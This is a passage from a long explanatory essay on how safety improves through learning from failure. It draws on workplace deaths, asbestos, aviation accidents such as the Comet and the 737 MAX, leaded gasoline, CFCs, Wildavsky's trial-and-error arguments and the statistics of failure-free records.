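Economists also attribute safer work to rising incomes, because richer workers are less willing to take the same risks. Suppose workers will accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year only for an extra $1,000 a year. A company with 10,000 such workers pays an extra $10 million a year in wages, and on average one of them dies each year from the added risk. The company would save money by removing the danger for less than $10 million a year. As people grow richer, they usually want more than $1,000 for the same risk, so the company can justify spending more on safety even if the law doesn't change.

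In *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940–1980* (2004), Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn compared wages in dangerous and safe industries. They estimated that the extra pay workers received for a given risk of death rose by 300 to 400 percent between 1940 and 1980, considerably faster than income per person.

This explanation holds only if workers know the risk and can find other work. The effect also seems to be slow. Americans became much richer during the 1960s, but injuries in manufacturing went up.

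Unions can find out about hazards, report violations and protect members who refuse dangerous work, which are hard for a worker to do alone. They also campaign for laws, and *A Short History of Occupational Safety and Health in the United States* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2020) treats OSHA as the product of a long struggle by workers. *Coal Mine Safety: Do Unions Make a Difference?* (Morantz, 2013) found that American coal mines with a union had fewer deaths and serious injuries from 1993 to 2010 than similar mines without one. The same federal rules applied to both, so how well people followed them seems to have mattered.

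Zoorob (2018), in *Does 'right to work' imperil the right to health*, studied state laws that weaken unions by letting workers avoid paying for them. He estimated that these laws had increased the rate of work deaths by about 14 percent by reducing union membership. The estimate assumes that the laws affect deaths only through unions, but a state that passes such a law may also attract more dangerous industries or spend less on safety enforcement.

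### Work that moved abroad

A country's workplace death rate can fall because its companies import materials and goods they used to produce at home. In the late 1960s about 150 people a year died in British mines and quarries, roughly as many as died each year in all British workplaces in the late 2010s. Britain closed its deep coal mines but for years kept burning coal mined in other countries.

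Moving dangerous work abroad was probably not the main cause of the fall in US workplace deaths between 1980 and 1996. Loomis and colleagues' figures imply that shifts in employment between industries accounted for about a sixth of the fall, and much of that shift had nothing to do with foreign trade. Relocation could still have contributed more than this, because a company that sends its most dangerous tasks abroad and keeps the rest lowers its industry's death rate without any shift between industries.

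Worldwide, deaths from injuries at work fell by 47 percent between 1990 and 2016, from 22.6 to 12.0 per 100,000 people, according to *Global and regional burden of disease and injury in 2016*. These are estimates from statistical models, since many countries keep poor records. But a fall of that size is hard to explain by dangerous work moving between countries, because worldwide figures include the countries that received the work.

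Work remains much more dangerous in poorer countries. *Disparities in Unintentional Occupational Injury Mortality* estimates that 328,035 people died of accidental injuries at work in 2016, over 92 percent of them in low- and middle-income countries. The death rate there was 7.0 per 100,000 people, compared with 3.1 in rich countries. Many of those deaths are in farming and construction for local customers, so the gap doesn't measure how much dangerous work rich countries have moved abroad.

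### Asbestos and the deaths nobody counts

Counts of fatal injuries also leave out nearly everyone who dies of a disease caused by work. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2023 that about 2.93 million people died from work-related causes in 2019, about 330,000 of them from accidents and 2.6 million from diseases. The total depends on which illnesses researchers attribute to work, and this one includes heart disease and strokes linked to long working hours.

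Deaths from some work-related diseases have fallen more slowly than deaths from injuries at work. The worldwide death rate from cancer-causing substances at work fell by only 10 percent between 1990 and 2016, from 15.0 to 13.5 per 100,000 people. Injuries at work killed many more people than these substances did in 1990, but fewer in 2016.

Builders and shipyards used asbestos, a mineral, largely because it does not burn, so it was a safety product. People who breathe its fibers can develop mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, usually several decades later. In Britain, the government doctor Edward Merewether and the factory inspector Charles Price reported in 1930 that about a quarter of the asbestos workers they examined had scarred lungs. Rules made in 1931 required factories to control the dust, but did little for people who cut and fitted asbestos on building sites and in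 shipyards. Britain did not ban the last type of asbestos until 1999.

Mesothelioma killed 2,146 people in Britain in 2024, about 17 times as many as died in accidents at work in the year to March 2026. The number is falling, from an average of 2,508 a year between 2011 and 2020, according to the British Safety Council's *Britain records lowest ever annual worker fatalities, HSE statistics show* (2026). Asbestos, which causes mesothelioma, also causes lung cancer, and XpertHR's *The price of poor practice* attributes 3,909 of Britain's 8,010 occupational cancer deaths in 2005 to asbestos. HSE estimates that past exposure to asbestos, other dusts and chemicals causes about 13,000 deaths a year from cancer and lung disease, roughly a hundred times the number of fatal accidents at work.

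Most of the people who died breathed the dust decades ago, so these deaths don't show that British workplaces are so dangerous today. Because of the same delay, today's low accident rate doesn't show what current workers are breathing. A collapsed roof or an unguarded gear injures people at once, so employers, insurers and inspectors could see which precautions worked. Asbestos took so long to make people ill that companies went on installing it for decades after doctors had described the harm. The three forces that did most to reduce accidents were also weaker against asbestos: workers couldn't demand extra pay for a risk they didn't know about, compensation insurers often couldn't tell which employer had caused a cancer, and an inspector who saw no injuries had less reason to visit.

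## Aviation: how an industry learned from its accidents

Flying is much better suited to learning from failure than asbestos use was, because investigators start looking for the cause of an airliner crash within hours, whereas asbestos killed people decades after they had breathed it. Flying has also become much safer. In 1929 there were 51 fatal crashes of commercial aircraft, about one for every million miles flown. John Downer, in a book review of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, notes that the same rate today would mean over 7,000 fatal crashes a year. By the airlines' own count, there were eight in 2025.

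### Fifty years of safer flights

In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated how often passengers died on commercial flights worldwide, counting deliberate attacks as well as accidents. Their results below come from MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
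| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk per boarding fell by a factor of 39, or about 5.3 halvings. The midpoints of the first and last periods are 47.5 years apart, so the risk halved about every nine years.

Barnett counts boardings because passengers want to know their chance of dying on the flight they are about to take. Most crashes happen near takeoff or landing, so deaths per mile could fall just because airlines flew longer routes. Whether American road travel had become safer since 1913 depended on the choice of divisor. That choice matters much less in aviation, because the number of deaths fell even though far more people flew. Cirium, an aviation data company, puts the average at about 1,000 passenger deaths a year before 2000, 304 in the 2010s and 137 from 2020 to 2024, though the pandemic reduced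 flying in the last period.

Some countries have gained much more than others. In 2018–2022 a passenger's risk of death was about 1 in 80 million boardings in the countries with the best records, including the United States, China and most of Europe. It was about the same in a second group that includes India and Brazil. In the rest of the world it was 36.5 times as high as in the first group, or about 1 in 2.2 million, which is close to the world average of twenty years earlier. India's record suggests that a country does not have to be rich to have safe air travel.

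Barnett and Reig Torra left deaths from Covid-19 out of these rates and estimated separately that infections on aircraft led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022. In their estimate for the United States, most of the dead caught the virus from someone infected through air travel and had not flown themselves. At the average rate for 2020 to 2024, crashes would take about 35 years to kill as many passengers.

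### Why one crash moves the yearly figure

The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, counted 394 deaths on board in 2025, up from 244 in 2024. Most of them happened on June 12, when an Air India Boeing 787 crashed after takeoff from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. Without that crash, the total on board would have been 153, well below the year before.

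IATA also publishes a "fatality risk", which removes the effect of an aircraft's size. IATA counts each accident as the share of people on board who died, so a crash with no survivors counts as 1 whether the plane carried ten people or three hundred, and then divides the total by the number of flights. The risk rose from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025. With 38.7 million flights in 2025, that is equivalent to between six and seven crashes without survivors, compared with about two the year before. The Air India crash accounts for most of the deaths in 2025, but it counts as only one of those crashes and explains only about a quarter of the rise in fatality risk.

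When accidents are this rare, chance alone can produce large swings in the yearly count. If the underlying risk causes an average of six fatal accidents a year, more than a quarter of years will have four or fewer, and another quarter will have eight or more.

Accident totals also depend on what each organization counts. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, reported in July 2026 that fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, while deaths rose from 296 to 387. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) counted a rise in fatal accidents from seven to eight. ICAO's figures cover only scheduled flights, while IATA's also include other commercial flights such as charters, which probably explains part of the difference.

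Averages over several years are more informative. IATA counted one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. At that pace, the accident rate would halve in about 13 years rather than nine. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) puts the five-year average fatality risk at 0.21 in 2016, 0.12 in 2019 and 0.12 again in 2025. The long improvement may have slowed, though flying has not clearly become more dangerous.

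### How one crash changes other aircraft

After a crash, investigators collect the wreckage and look for the flight recorders. One recorder stores measurements such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls, and the other stores the sounds in the cockpit. The recorders are especially valuable because the crew often dies in the crash.

Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the country where an accident happens must ensure that it is investigated. The purpose is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation, so investigators can criticize the regulator without judging their own work.

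Once investigators know the cause, they recommend changes to the aircraft, the training or the procedures, but they usually cannot impose them. If the aircraft is at fault, the regulator can issue an *airworthiness directive*, which requires the owners of all similar aircraft to inspect or repair them by a deadline or stop flying them. A crack that brings down one plane can therefore lead to repairs on thousands of others.

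People can learn with even less harm from a *near miss*, an event that could have caused a disaster but did not. In 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and barely missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Two years later, NASA began running a confidential reporting system for the FAA. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report their mistakes, NASA removes their names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Because the regulator is the FAA and not NASA, people have less reason to fear telling NASA what they did.

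Many countries do not complete this process. IATA found that only 63 percent of investigations of accidents from 2019 to 2023 produced a report that met the treaty's requirements. The share was lowest in Africa, at 19 percent, and African airlines also had the highest accident rate. Missing reports may contribute to that rate, but poorer airports and weaker oversight could explain both the missing reports and the accidents.

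### The Comet

The British de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. It flew higher than earlier airliners, in thinner air, so its cabin had to hold more pressure. Each flight stretched the metal skin and then let it relax. Repeated stretching can start tiny cracks that grow until the metal breaks, a process called *metal fatigue*. De Havilland knew about this danger and had tested a section of cabin, which lasted about 18,000 pressure cycles, far more than the number of flights the company expected any Comet to make.

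In May 1953 a Comet broke up near Calcutta, killing all 43 people on board. The Indian inquiry blamed a thundersquall, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, and recommended a closer study of the wreckage to find out what had failed first. In January 1954 another Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35. BOAC, which operated it, grounded its other Comets. De Havilland did not know the cause, so its engineers recommended more than 60 modifications to everything that looked weak, according to This Day in Aviation. BOAC resumed flights in March. Two weeks later a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21, and the British government withdrew the Comet's permission to fly.

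The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, then put a whole Comet in a tank of water and raised and lowered the cabin pressure to imitate flights. It used water because water hardly compresses, whereas compressed air would have made a failing cabin explode and destroy the evidence. The cabin split at the corner of an escape-hatch window after 3,060 cycles, counting those from the aircraft's earlier flights, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*. The Comet that crashed near Elba had gone through only 1,290 cycles.

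The tank test suggested fatigue, but investigators still needed evidence from the crash. By the end of August, salvage crews using an underwater television camera had raised 70 percent of the Elba aircraft. The wreckage included a piece of cabin with signs of fatigue where the break had begun. A public inquiry concluded in 1955 that the cabin had failed first, in the same way as the one in the tank.

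De Havilland's own test had misled the company because it used a piece of cabin that the company had already strength-tested at about twice the normal pressure. The earlier test had stretched the metal around the window corners, making it more resistant to cracking. The airlines' Comets had never been under so much pressure, so they cracked much sooner.

Later Comets had stronger cabins and rounded windows. The inquiry published its findings, so other manufacturers could avoid the same mistake without losing any aircraft. But an earlier inquiry had accepted a wrong, or at least incomplete, explanation for the first crash, and the modifications made after the second crash did not address the fault.

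### Why airliners are more reliable than tests can show

Downer (2024) argues in *Rational Accidents* that tests and calculations could never have made airliners as reliable as they are. Regulators require a critical system to run for an average of a billion hours before a catastrophic failure. Downer (2017) points out in *The Aviation Paradox* that a single system would have to run for more than 114,000 years to show that it meets this requirement.

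Engineers use backups to protect against part failures. If two parts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight, and either can do the job alone, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100 million. But this assumes that the failures are independent, which they may not be. Birds fly in flocks, for example, so a plane that loses one engine to a bird is more likely to lose the other. If just one failure in a hundred takes out both parts, the true chance is about 1 in a million, a hundred times the calculated figure. Engineers also cannot test for a danger they have not thought of, as the Comet showed.

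Yet most airliners have turned out to be about as reliable as regulators predicted. Downer argues that this is because regulators are really relying on how earlier aircraft performed. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so new types closely resemble old ones. Airlines fly thousands of similar aircraft for many hours a day, which exposes flaws that appear only in rare conditions. Engineers study and correct those flaws, and the corrections stay useful because the next aircraft is much the same.

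Some flaws take decades to appear. In 1988, part of the cabin roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 that had flown nearly 90,000 times, killing a flight attendant. Many small fatigue cracks had joined up. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) treats this accident alongside the Comet as a source of lessons for later designs.

Downer's argument is a serious problem for Crawford's third premise, that the process behind past safety gains will also work on future technology. Manufacturers learned to make one kind of aircraft reliable, partly by delaying or rejecting inventions that would have saved fuel. They put electronic flight controls and composite materials in airliners only after air forces had used them for decades. If Downer is right, engineers who start on a very different machine have to discover most of its flaws from scratch.

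The argument does not fully explain the fall in deaths, because mechanical failure causes only a minority of crashes. Barnett also credits better training, regulators and investigators, and technology such as collision-warning systems. Airlines could add those systems without changing how the aircraft flew. Jet engines were a more radical change, but eventually proved much more reliable than the piston engines they replaced. Aviation's history therefore supports being cautious about new designs, but not rejecting them all.

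### Concorde and nuclear reactors

Concorde, the supersonic airliner, is Downer's main example of an aircraft that broke with the usual design. It needed a different wing, special alloys and a nose that tilted so the pilots could see the runway. Only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights between 1976 and 2003. One crashed near Paris in 2000. At a rate of one fatal crash per million flights, the chance of any fatal crash in 50,000 flights would have been only about 5 percent. This supports Downer's view that Concorde was less reliable, although one accident is not enough to estimate a rate precisely.

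Nuclear reactors have accumulated far fewer hours of operation than airliners. Even if all of the roughly 400 reactors that existed in 2011 had run since the mid-1950s, they would have accumulated only about 200 million hours. Airlines now fly that many hours in less than three years, assuming an average flight of two hours. Reactors also vary much more than airliners do. After the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that other plants had different designs. Downer replies that if an accident at one plant is weak evidence about the safety of another, then so are years without an accident.

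He concludes that regulators have to judge reactors mainly by tests and calculations, a method he thinks only appears to work for aircraft. He therefore expects reactors to be less reliable than regulators calculate, and wants governments to study the consequences of a meltdown instead of treating it as too unlikely to plan for. They might then plan evacuations for a much larger area, or allow fewer sites with several reactors side by side, where one failure can endanger the others.

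The nuclear industry could copy part of aviation's method. France built dozens of reactors to a few standard designs, which lets operators apply a lesson from one plant to many. Engineers can also learn from failed pumps and other minor faults without a meltdown. But these measures would not provide nearly as much experience as millions of flights. Society also tolerated decades in which crashes killed about 1,000 airline passengers a year, and it would hardly accept a long series of meltdowns for the sake of better reactors. Whether nuclear power is more dangerous than the alternatives depends on its whole record and on what else would produce the electricity, so uncertainty about a reactor's reliability is not enough by itself to show that it is.

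### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX appears to fit Downer's recommendation because it was a new version of a plane Boeing had made since the 1960s, with larger, more efficient engines. But the position of the new engines could make the nose rise too far. Boeing added software called MCAS instead of redesigning the plane, so that the MAX would handle like the previous model, as Communications of the ACM explains. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. Boeing intended the software to work without the pilots noticing and left it out of their manual. On any one flight, MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors.

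In October 2018 a sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew stop it, and they landed safely. The crew's written report left out important details, so information about the near miss did not reach the people who needed it. The next day the same aircraft crashed with a different crew, killing 189 people.

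The FAA then issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond, while Boeing worked on new software. In December the FAA estimated that without a correction the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let airlines keep flying the aircraft. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for the same basic reason, killing 157, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. The FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020. As with the Comet, the first remedy was inadequate, and the fleet was grounded only after another crash.

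People disagreed about who was at fault. MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024) quotes the American congressman Sam Graves, who claimed that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. Others blamed Boeing's design or the FAA, which had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing. Better training might have helped, but pilots could hardly train for a system they had never heard of, and the design made a single false reading much more dangerous than it needed to be.

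In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer attributes the MAX crashes to avoidable design shortcomings rather than hidden flaws that only long service can reveal. Engineers already knew that a critical system should not depend on one sensor. The crashes therefore don't refute his explanation of why airliners are usually reliable, but they show that a long record with one design can create false confidence. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to make the MAX seem unchanged, because airlines could then avoid expensive retraining. Regulators had to judge whether the modification was minor, and Downer argues that no rule can perfectly define what counts as minor.

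Both crashes also happened in the group of countries with the worst safety records, so those records partly reflect a mistake by an American manufacturer and its regulator.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of another MAX over Oregon because workers had not put back the bolts that held it. Nobody died, partly because the seats beside the hole were empty. Downer thought the error was worrying because it was so simple. He saw it as a sign that Boeing's managers had become less willing to make costly choices whose benefits might take decades to appear. If he is right, the accident rate could stay low for years while the habits that made it low disappear.

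## When trial and error makes things safer

Airlines learned much of what makes flying safe from crashes and near misses. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Aaron Wildavsky argued that societies discover most of their safety this way, by using things and finding out what goes wrong. He contrasted trial and error with *trial without error*, his name for the demand that nobody try anything until someone has shown it to be harmless. He criticized, among others, the economist David Pearce, who wanted to hold back new technologies until the problems they would cause had been solved.

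Wildavsky's main objection was that the same things usually do both good and harm. In *Aaron Wildavsky*, an interview with Michael Phillips, he gave the example of chlorine, which kills germs in drinking water but also forms chloroform, a weak carcinogen. A regulator who banned every carcinogen would bring back diseases much worse than the small risk of cancer. People therefore have to look for the best mix of benefit and harm, and they learn much of what they need to know only by using the product.

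Forbidding a trial also leaves existing dangers in place. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* (1979), Wildavsky wrote that fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so more faults stay uncorrected. He thought a requirement of trial without error would have ruled out the steam engine. A ban can also push people toward something worse. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a review of Wildavsky's book, points out that people who cannot buy one artificial sweetener will use more of another, and that if safety rules make flying expensive, some travelers will drive instead.

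Wildavsky called the two broad strategies *anticipation*, which means preventing foreseen dangers, and *resilience*, which means coping with dangers and learning from them once they appear. In an article for Econlib, he and his son Adam explained that to prevent a danger, people must know what will happen, how likely it is and how to stop it without making things worse. To recover from one, they need resources that are useful against many dangers, such as wealth, scientific knowledge and good organization. For example, nobody foresaw AIDS, but an existing biotechnology industry could start work on it.

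Anticipation can also waste those resources on false alarms. Suppose that scientists suspect 100 new chemicals and that five are dangerous. Banning all 100 avoids the harm from those five but gives up 95 useful products. Allowing all 100 keeps the useful products, but people find out which five are dangerous by getting hurt. Allowing them may well be the better policy if each dangerous chemical makes ten people ill before anyone notices, but not if one of them kills a million people first.

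Extra precautions can create new hazards. Wildavsky and Nichols warned in *Nuclear Power Regulation* that a nuclear plant's safety systems may interfere with one another, so adding more does not always make the plant safer.

### When Wildavsky preferred prevention

According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short 1990), Wildavsky did favor anticipation when people can predict a danger well and also know what to do about it. When forecasters can see a hurricane coming and residents have somewhere to go, for example, a city should evacuate them. If people have only one of the two kinds of knowledge, he recommended more resilience and less anticipation. Engineers know how to strengthen a building against earthquakes, for instance, but not when the next one will come.

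This rule may require too much knowledge. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* notes that Venetians during the Black Death knew something was spreading the disease, but not that it was a bacterium. Such partial knowledge can be enough to justify isolating sick people.

The rule also depends on what people know and does not account for how bad the harm could be. Elsewhere, Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, and in his 1979 letter he proposed guarding against only "the most likely or most dangerous" evils. But he gave no clear way to decide when a danger is too large to leave to trial and error. Martin Katzman (1988), in a review of *Searching for Safety*, suggested prevention for familiar technologies whose accidents are not catastrophic, and a general capacity to respond for unfamiliar ones.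 This does not resolve the hardest case, in which people know too little about a new technology to prevent a catastrophe but cannot accept one as a way to learn.

The philosopher Robert Goodin had raised this problem in *No Moral Nukes* (1980), an article against nuclear power that Wildavsky discussed in his book. Goodin argued that trial and error is appropriate only if people have good reason to expect errors to be small and can recognize and correct them immediately. He thought nuclear power met neither condition, because a reactor that can have a small accident can also have a large one, and radiation may cause cancers that appear too late for anyone to change the policy.

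Wildavsky distrusted arguments of this form because people can imagine a disaster from almost any new technology, so the smallest conceivable chance of one could stop all change. He also wanted critics to compare nuclear power with the energy sources that would replace it. He wrote his letter four days after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and even then he opposed a special standard for reactors. But he said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the energy industry, because a country with several energy sources can cope if one fails.

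Using several sources of energy protects the electricity supply but does not make a meltdown any smaller, so it answers only part of Goodin's objection. The record since then partly supports each side. At Three Mile Island, people within fifty miles received an average dose of less than 1 percent of a year's natural background radiation, according to *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse 1988), and American operators learned a great deal from the accident. Seven years later, the explosion at Chernobyl spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Goodin's two conditions are sound, but whether nuclear power fails them badly enough to be rejected depends on how often large accidents happen and how much harm the alternatives do.

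### Six conditions for learning from failure

Morone and Woodhouse, two political scientists who studied how the United States regulates dangerous technologies, added to Goodin's list of difficulties. Some trials expose the whole planet, and some damage is irreversible. There are also too many hazards to watch closely, since Americans were using more than 60,000 commercial chemicals. Together with the history of aviation, these difficulties suggest six conditions that have to hold for a failure to make the next trial safer:

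1. **Each loss is bounded.** Enough people and institutions survive a failure to learn from it, and the lesson is worth what it cost.
2. **People notice failures soon.** Otherwise they go on spreading the hazard while the harm builds up.
3. **Investigators can identify the cause.** If they blame the wrong thing, the next trial has the same fault.
4. **Similar trials follow.** A lesson about one machine is of little use if the next works differently.
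5. **Someone has the power and a reason to correct the fault.** A company may know about a danger and still profit from it.
6. **People can stop the harm.** It does not continue for long after they have found its cause.

Airliner crashes usually meet all six, while asbestos failed mainly because its victims became ill decades too late.

Wildavsky's own theory assumes the first condition. Under his "rule of sacrifice", a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks. For example, one company can go bankrupt because of a bad product while the others learn from its mistake. Short notes that spreading risks this way works only if one part's failure does not bring down the others.

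Short also doubted that companies would have enough reason to correct their faults. He pointed out that lawsuits had done little to deter companies from causing injuries that appear only years later, and that governments and unions also put short-term interests ahead of safety. Regulators can learn from trial and error too, although Wildavsky tended to associate it with the market and treat regulation as its opposite. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* proposes that agencies test some rules on randomly chosen companies and compare the results, much as researchers did with workplace inspections in California.

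### A drug that killed within weeks

Elixir Sulfanilamide, a drug that killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, met almost all of the conditions. Massengill began shipping it in early September, and by mid-October doctors in Tulsa had reported several deaths. The American Medical Association's laboratory quickly identified the solvent as the poison. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists then searched for the remaining bottles, using sales records and sometimes knocking on patients' doors (Carol Ballentine, *FDA Consumer*, 1981).

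They recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons that the company had made, so the deaths came from less than six gallons. If patients had drunk all 240 gallons, the same death rate would have killed about 4,000 people. Early warning and a clear cause prevented most of the possible harm, even though nobody had tested the drug.

The weak point was the FDA's limited power to act. The agency could seize the drug only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. The disaster is a good example of trial and error, but the lesson Congress drew from it in the 1938 drug law was to anticipate the dangers of future drugs.

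### A poison that worked slowly

General Motors and its partners began selling gasoline with a lead additive in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. Factory workers who made the additive absorbed large doses, and in October 1924 five of them died at a plant in New Jersey. The harm was quick and obvious. The makers suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee, which reported in 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban. Factories became more careful, so trial and error worked reasonably well for the workers.

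It failed for everyone else. The committee had examined only 252 men over a few months, and it warned that longer use might reveal slower harm. But the government did not continue the research. Most of the later work came from the toxicologist Robert Kehoe, whose laboratory the industry funded. Kehoe argued that lead was naturally present in the human body, citing his measurements of lead in Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic. Critics later pointed out that the villagers ate from lead-glazed dishes.

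A child who loses a few IQ points to lead has no symptom that a doctor would notice, so scientists had to look for harm in people who seemed well. They also had few unexposed people to compare them with, because by the middle of the century almost everyone had lead in their bodies. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural level of lead. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that children with a lot of lead in their baby teeth scored about four points lower on IQ tests than children with little. Morone and Woodhouse note that it took some twenty-five years to gather persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT, and even longer for lead.

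Leaded gasoline began to decline in the United States partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, a reason unrelated to lead's toxicity. Cars with converters needed unleaded fuel, so sales of leaded gasoline fell as these cars replaced older ones. Between 1976 and 1980, the average level of lead in Americans' blood dropped by 37 percent. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped only in 2021.

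This history supports one of Short's criticisms. Wildavsky had reasoned that because society becomes safer while people keep introducing new hazards, the new technologies must do more good than harm. Short replied that health improves partly because scientists and governments look for unnoticed hazards, and that Wildavsky's preferred policies might not have allowed governments to monitor as much. Death rates fell for decades while people used leaded gasoline, so the overall decline could not show that the gasoline was safe.

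### One atmosphere

Thomas Midgley, the General Motors engineer who discovered the lead additive, helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928. Refrigerators at the time used poisonous or flammable gases. CFCs were neither, so they made kitchens safer, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light, and this could cause millions of cases of skin cancer. Truthout's *Risky Advice* cites this as an example of a harm that officials had not considered possible until dissenting scientists warned of it.

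The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed damage to the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above Antarctica had fallen sharply. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs, in September 1987, shortly before researchers confirmed that chlorine from CFCs was responsible. Later agreements turned the limits into a ban. Paul Newman and colleagues estimated in 2009 that if CFC production had kept growing by 3 percent a year, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

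Ordinary trial and error could not have dealt with the hazard from CFCs. There is only one atmosphere, so people could not learn from damaging one how to manage the next. CFCs also stay in the air for decades, so the damage would have continued long after people stopped making them. Theory made up for the lack of repeated trials by giving scientists a reason to worry before the damage was visible. A treaty let governments act together, and companies could comply because they could develop substitutes.

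Short had argued that safety depends more on basic science than Wildavsky allowed, and CFCs are a strong example. But the theory of how CFCs destroy ozone had predicted a gradual loss around the world and missed the chemical reactions on polar clouds that caused the sudden loss over Antarctica. People were also lucky. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that industry could have developed similar compounds with bromine, which destroys far more ozone per atom than chlorine does. He thought there would then have been an ozone hole everywhere by the 1970s, before chemists understood what was happening.

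### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why slow harms are hard to correct, a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, they have built so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded gasoline was one of his examples. In 1923 carmakers could have prevented knocking by adding alcohol to the fuel instead. Fifty years later, the United States had about 100 million cars, many with engines designed for leaded fuel, and its refineries were equipped to supply it. When the government decided to act, it phased out the lead over more than twenty years so that drivers could keep their old cars.

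People can reduce the problem by learning about harms earlier or by keeping the technology easy to change. Collingridge put more trust in the second approach because he doubted that anyone could reliably forecast a technology's effects. He recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes are cheap and quick to correct. A town that buys several small power plants can replace one if it proves dangerous, while a town that has spent its whole budget on one large plant may have to keep it running. This approach resembles Wildavsky's preference for variety, but a large plant often produces cheaper electricity. Keeping a technology easy to change also helps only if people can still stop the harm after they discover it.

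### How much experience is enough?

A long record without failures shows that a technology is fairly safe, but showing that a serious accident is very unlikely takes a much longer one. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand's *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983) explains that after *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate could plausibly still be as high as about 3/*n*. After 300 operations without a death, for example, a surgeon's true death rate could still be about 1 in 100.

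To see why, let *p* be the chance of failure in each trial. The chance of getting through one trial safely is 1 − *p*, so the chance of getting through *n* trials safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual statistical standard, a failure rate is implausibly high if it would produce such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. The highest plausible rate is therefore the one for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

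Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the 95 percent upper bound. The clean record can't rule out a rate that high, though the true rate may be far lower.

Showing that a yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 years without a failure, because 3/*n* has to equal 1/1,000. People can gather this experience faster with many similar machines, since 100 machines running for 30 years also provide 3,000 machine-years.

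Nuclear power shows that a safety estimate can be made long before there is enough experience to confirm it. In 1975 the American government's Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Demonstrating a rate that low by experience alone would have taken about 60,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. American power reactors had run for only several hundred reactor-years when part of the core melted at Three Mile Island. If the estimate had been right, the chance of a meltdown by then would have been around 2 percent.

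The rule assumes that the trials are independent and have the same chance of failure. If 100 machines run the same faulty software, one event may make them all fail together, so 30 years without a failure may be little better evidence of safety than 30 years with one machine. The trials also have to resemble future use. A dam that has stood through 50 dry years may still fail in a flood.

Besides looking for a clean safety record, engineers can test parts, study near misses and use theory, as chemists did with CFCs. But if a technology could harm the whole world at once, each year provides only one trial, however many machines people build. Eighty years without a disaster would rule out only yearly risks above about 4 percent.

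## Disasters that leave no second chance

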